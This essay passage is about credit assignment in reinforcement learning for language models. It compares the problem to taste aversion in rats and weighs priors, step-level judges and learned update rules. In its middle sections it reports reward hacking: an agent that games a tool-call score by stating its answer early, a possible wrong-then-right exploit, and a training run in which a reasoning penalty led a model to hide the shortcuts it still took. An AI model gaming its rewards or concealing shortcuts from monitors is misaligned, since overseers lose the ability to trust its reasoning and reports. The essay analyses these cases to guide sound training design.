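Swallowed poisons have caused nausea throughout the evolution of mammals, so a bias toward blaming food for nausea still helps rats as it helped their ancestors. In training, the decisions that matter can change within weeks. A model may at first fail mostly because of arithmetic errors. Once it rarely makes them, its choice of plan matters more, and a rule that favours calculations assigns credit to the wrong steps. A prior taken from the model's own judgements can change along with the model. But Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says it is unresolved how the speed at which such signals change relates to the stability of learning.

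Nausea also gives a rat information about its cause, so the rat can weigh possible causes differently after illness than after a shock. A score of 0 gives much less information about its cause. The model may have misread the question, chosen a bad plan, made a slip or put the answer in the wrong format, and each calls for a different prior. Khandoga and colleagues' method, which looked for arithmetic, did not help with programming.

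More informative outcomes would help. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can locate a proof's first error. In the idealized version of the paper's credit scheme, each correct step before the first error gets a positive signal, the error gets a negative one and later steps get zero. The paper presents this scheme as a guide, without a guarantee, because the true value of each partial proof is unknown.

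The number of attempts matters even more. A rat has to learn from a single poisoning, even at the cost of some mistaken aversions, whereas a model can average over thousands of attempts. Averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose the correct push on some choice is 1. Uniform credit gives 1 on average, but single rollouts typically vary by 10 in either direction. A prior reduces this variation to 2 but shifts the average to 1.2. The expected squared error is

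error = bias² + variation² ÷ number of rollouts

| Rollouts | Error with uniform credit | Error with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.044 |
| 2,400 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.040 |

With these invented numbers, the prior is better up to 2,400 rollouts and worse after that. Over many training updates, the same bias can also build up while the noise partly cancels. This suggests using a prior most when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, as with agents that work for hours, and reducing its influence as evidence accumulates.

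### What if the model can influence the judge?

A rat's aversion doesn't change which foods are poisonous. But a language model writes the steps that a judge rates, so training can teach it to write steps that get high ratings whether or not they help.

In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using step-level reward models, which are networks trained to score each step of reasoning. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels would not scale. Third, DeepSeek thought that a learned judge would inevitably lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended, and that retraining the judge would complicate the whole process. DeepSeek still considered such judges useful for ranking finished answers.

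Some of these problems have become easier in particular settings. An agent's tool calls have clear boundaries, and Lean can check the steps of a formal proof. Samanta and colleagues let the model name a suspicious thought, but they used that guess only to choose where to restart and assigned credit using the final reward. Elsewhere, judging steps is still difficult. Of 42 credit methods that Zhang examined closely, 32 were designed for intermediate steps whose correctness is hard to verify. Zhang treats judges' scores as stand-ins for causal credit unless researchers have checked them against what happens when the model actually continues.

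Feng and colleagues encountered a way of gaming such scores. Their program interrupts the agent before and after its tool calls to ask for an answer, and each answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong. When they rewarded the sum of the two scores, the agent could earn more by writing its conclusion early, where the first question would pick it up. They therefore reward the difference:

value of the tool calls = score after them − score before them

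An agent that has the right answer before the calls now gets 1 − 1 = 0. Feng and colleagues also give this signal only 0.15 times the weight of the final result, which limits the damage if the signal is wrong.

An agent that knows the answer could also exploit this difference by giving a wrong answer before the tool call and the right one afterwards, earning 1 − (−1) = 2. Full potential-based shaping would remove this incentive by penalizing the earlier drop in the agent's score. Feng and colleagues reward only the change across the tool calls, and they describe their link to shaping theory as a "soundness argument" rather than a guarantee.

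Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally fell on the model's written reasoning. The reasoning changed more than the behaviour did. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

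If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

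The penalty in effect assigned blame for a shortcut to the words about it. But a model can stop writing those words and still take shortcuts. Uniform credit also assigns blame to the reasoning when an attempt fails. However, if the judge sees only the final result, a shortcut gets the same blame whether or not the model discusses it, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

### Where could a good prior come from?

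Developers can write a prior by hand, as Selvakumar did with the rule favouring actions that change the state of a task. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but it covers only the causes its designer thought of. Pretraining supplies broader knowledge, but a model that judges its own attempts may overlook the mistakes it made in them.

The closest parallel to evolution is to search for the learning rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* described a search for a whole update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) later expanded this approach in work published in *Nature* (*disco rl*). They trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment. All the agents learned through a shared network, which turned their predictions and rewards into updates. The network started with random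 settings, so it was useless as a learning rule at first. The program repeatedly measured how well the agents performed and adjusted the network to make them learn better.

The researchers first developed a rule on 57 Atari games, then a second on those games plus two more varied sets of environments. They tested both rules in environments not used to develop either one, including Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. The rules matched or beat the best human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, and they improved when developed on more numerous and varied environments. The agents also learned to predict useful things that nobody had specified, such as large rewards coming soon.

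Like the fruit flies in Dunlap and Stephens's experiment, these agents learned with a rule shaped by past performance. Unlike natural selection, the search calculates how to improve the rule instead of relying on useful mutations. It may not have found anything like a rat's bias towards particular causes, since a rule can speed up learning for many reasons. The experiments used games and simulated worlds, not long written reasoning. A similar search for language models would require training many models to evaluate each rule, and the resulting rule might work only on tasks like those used in the search.

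### Why not keep credit uniform and scale up?

Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. Uniform credit fits that pattern because it is simple, it doesn't require judging individual steps, and more rollouts reduce its noise. It was also good enough to train R1.

Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence about scaling. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, using groups of two, four or eight attempts per problem. In every case, the attempts' contributions to the update lay mostly along about two independent directions, so extra attempts added little variety. The model still learned faster with larger groups because they gave better estimates of which way to update it. Mishra and colleagues expect diminishing returns from making groups larger.

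Adding rollouts is less attractive for long attempts, which are noisier and take more computation to repeat, and it does not help with a problem on which every attempt fails. A fair comparison would give uniform credit the same total computing time as the alternative, with the difference used for extra rollouts. Khandoga and colleagues' masking brought a small gain but made training take much longer, so extra rollouts might have achieved as much. This objection is weaker for Samanta and colleagues' restarts, because they beat GRPO on programming problems with about the same number of rollouts.
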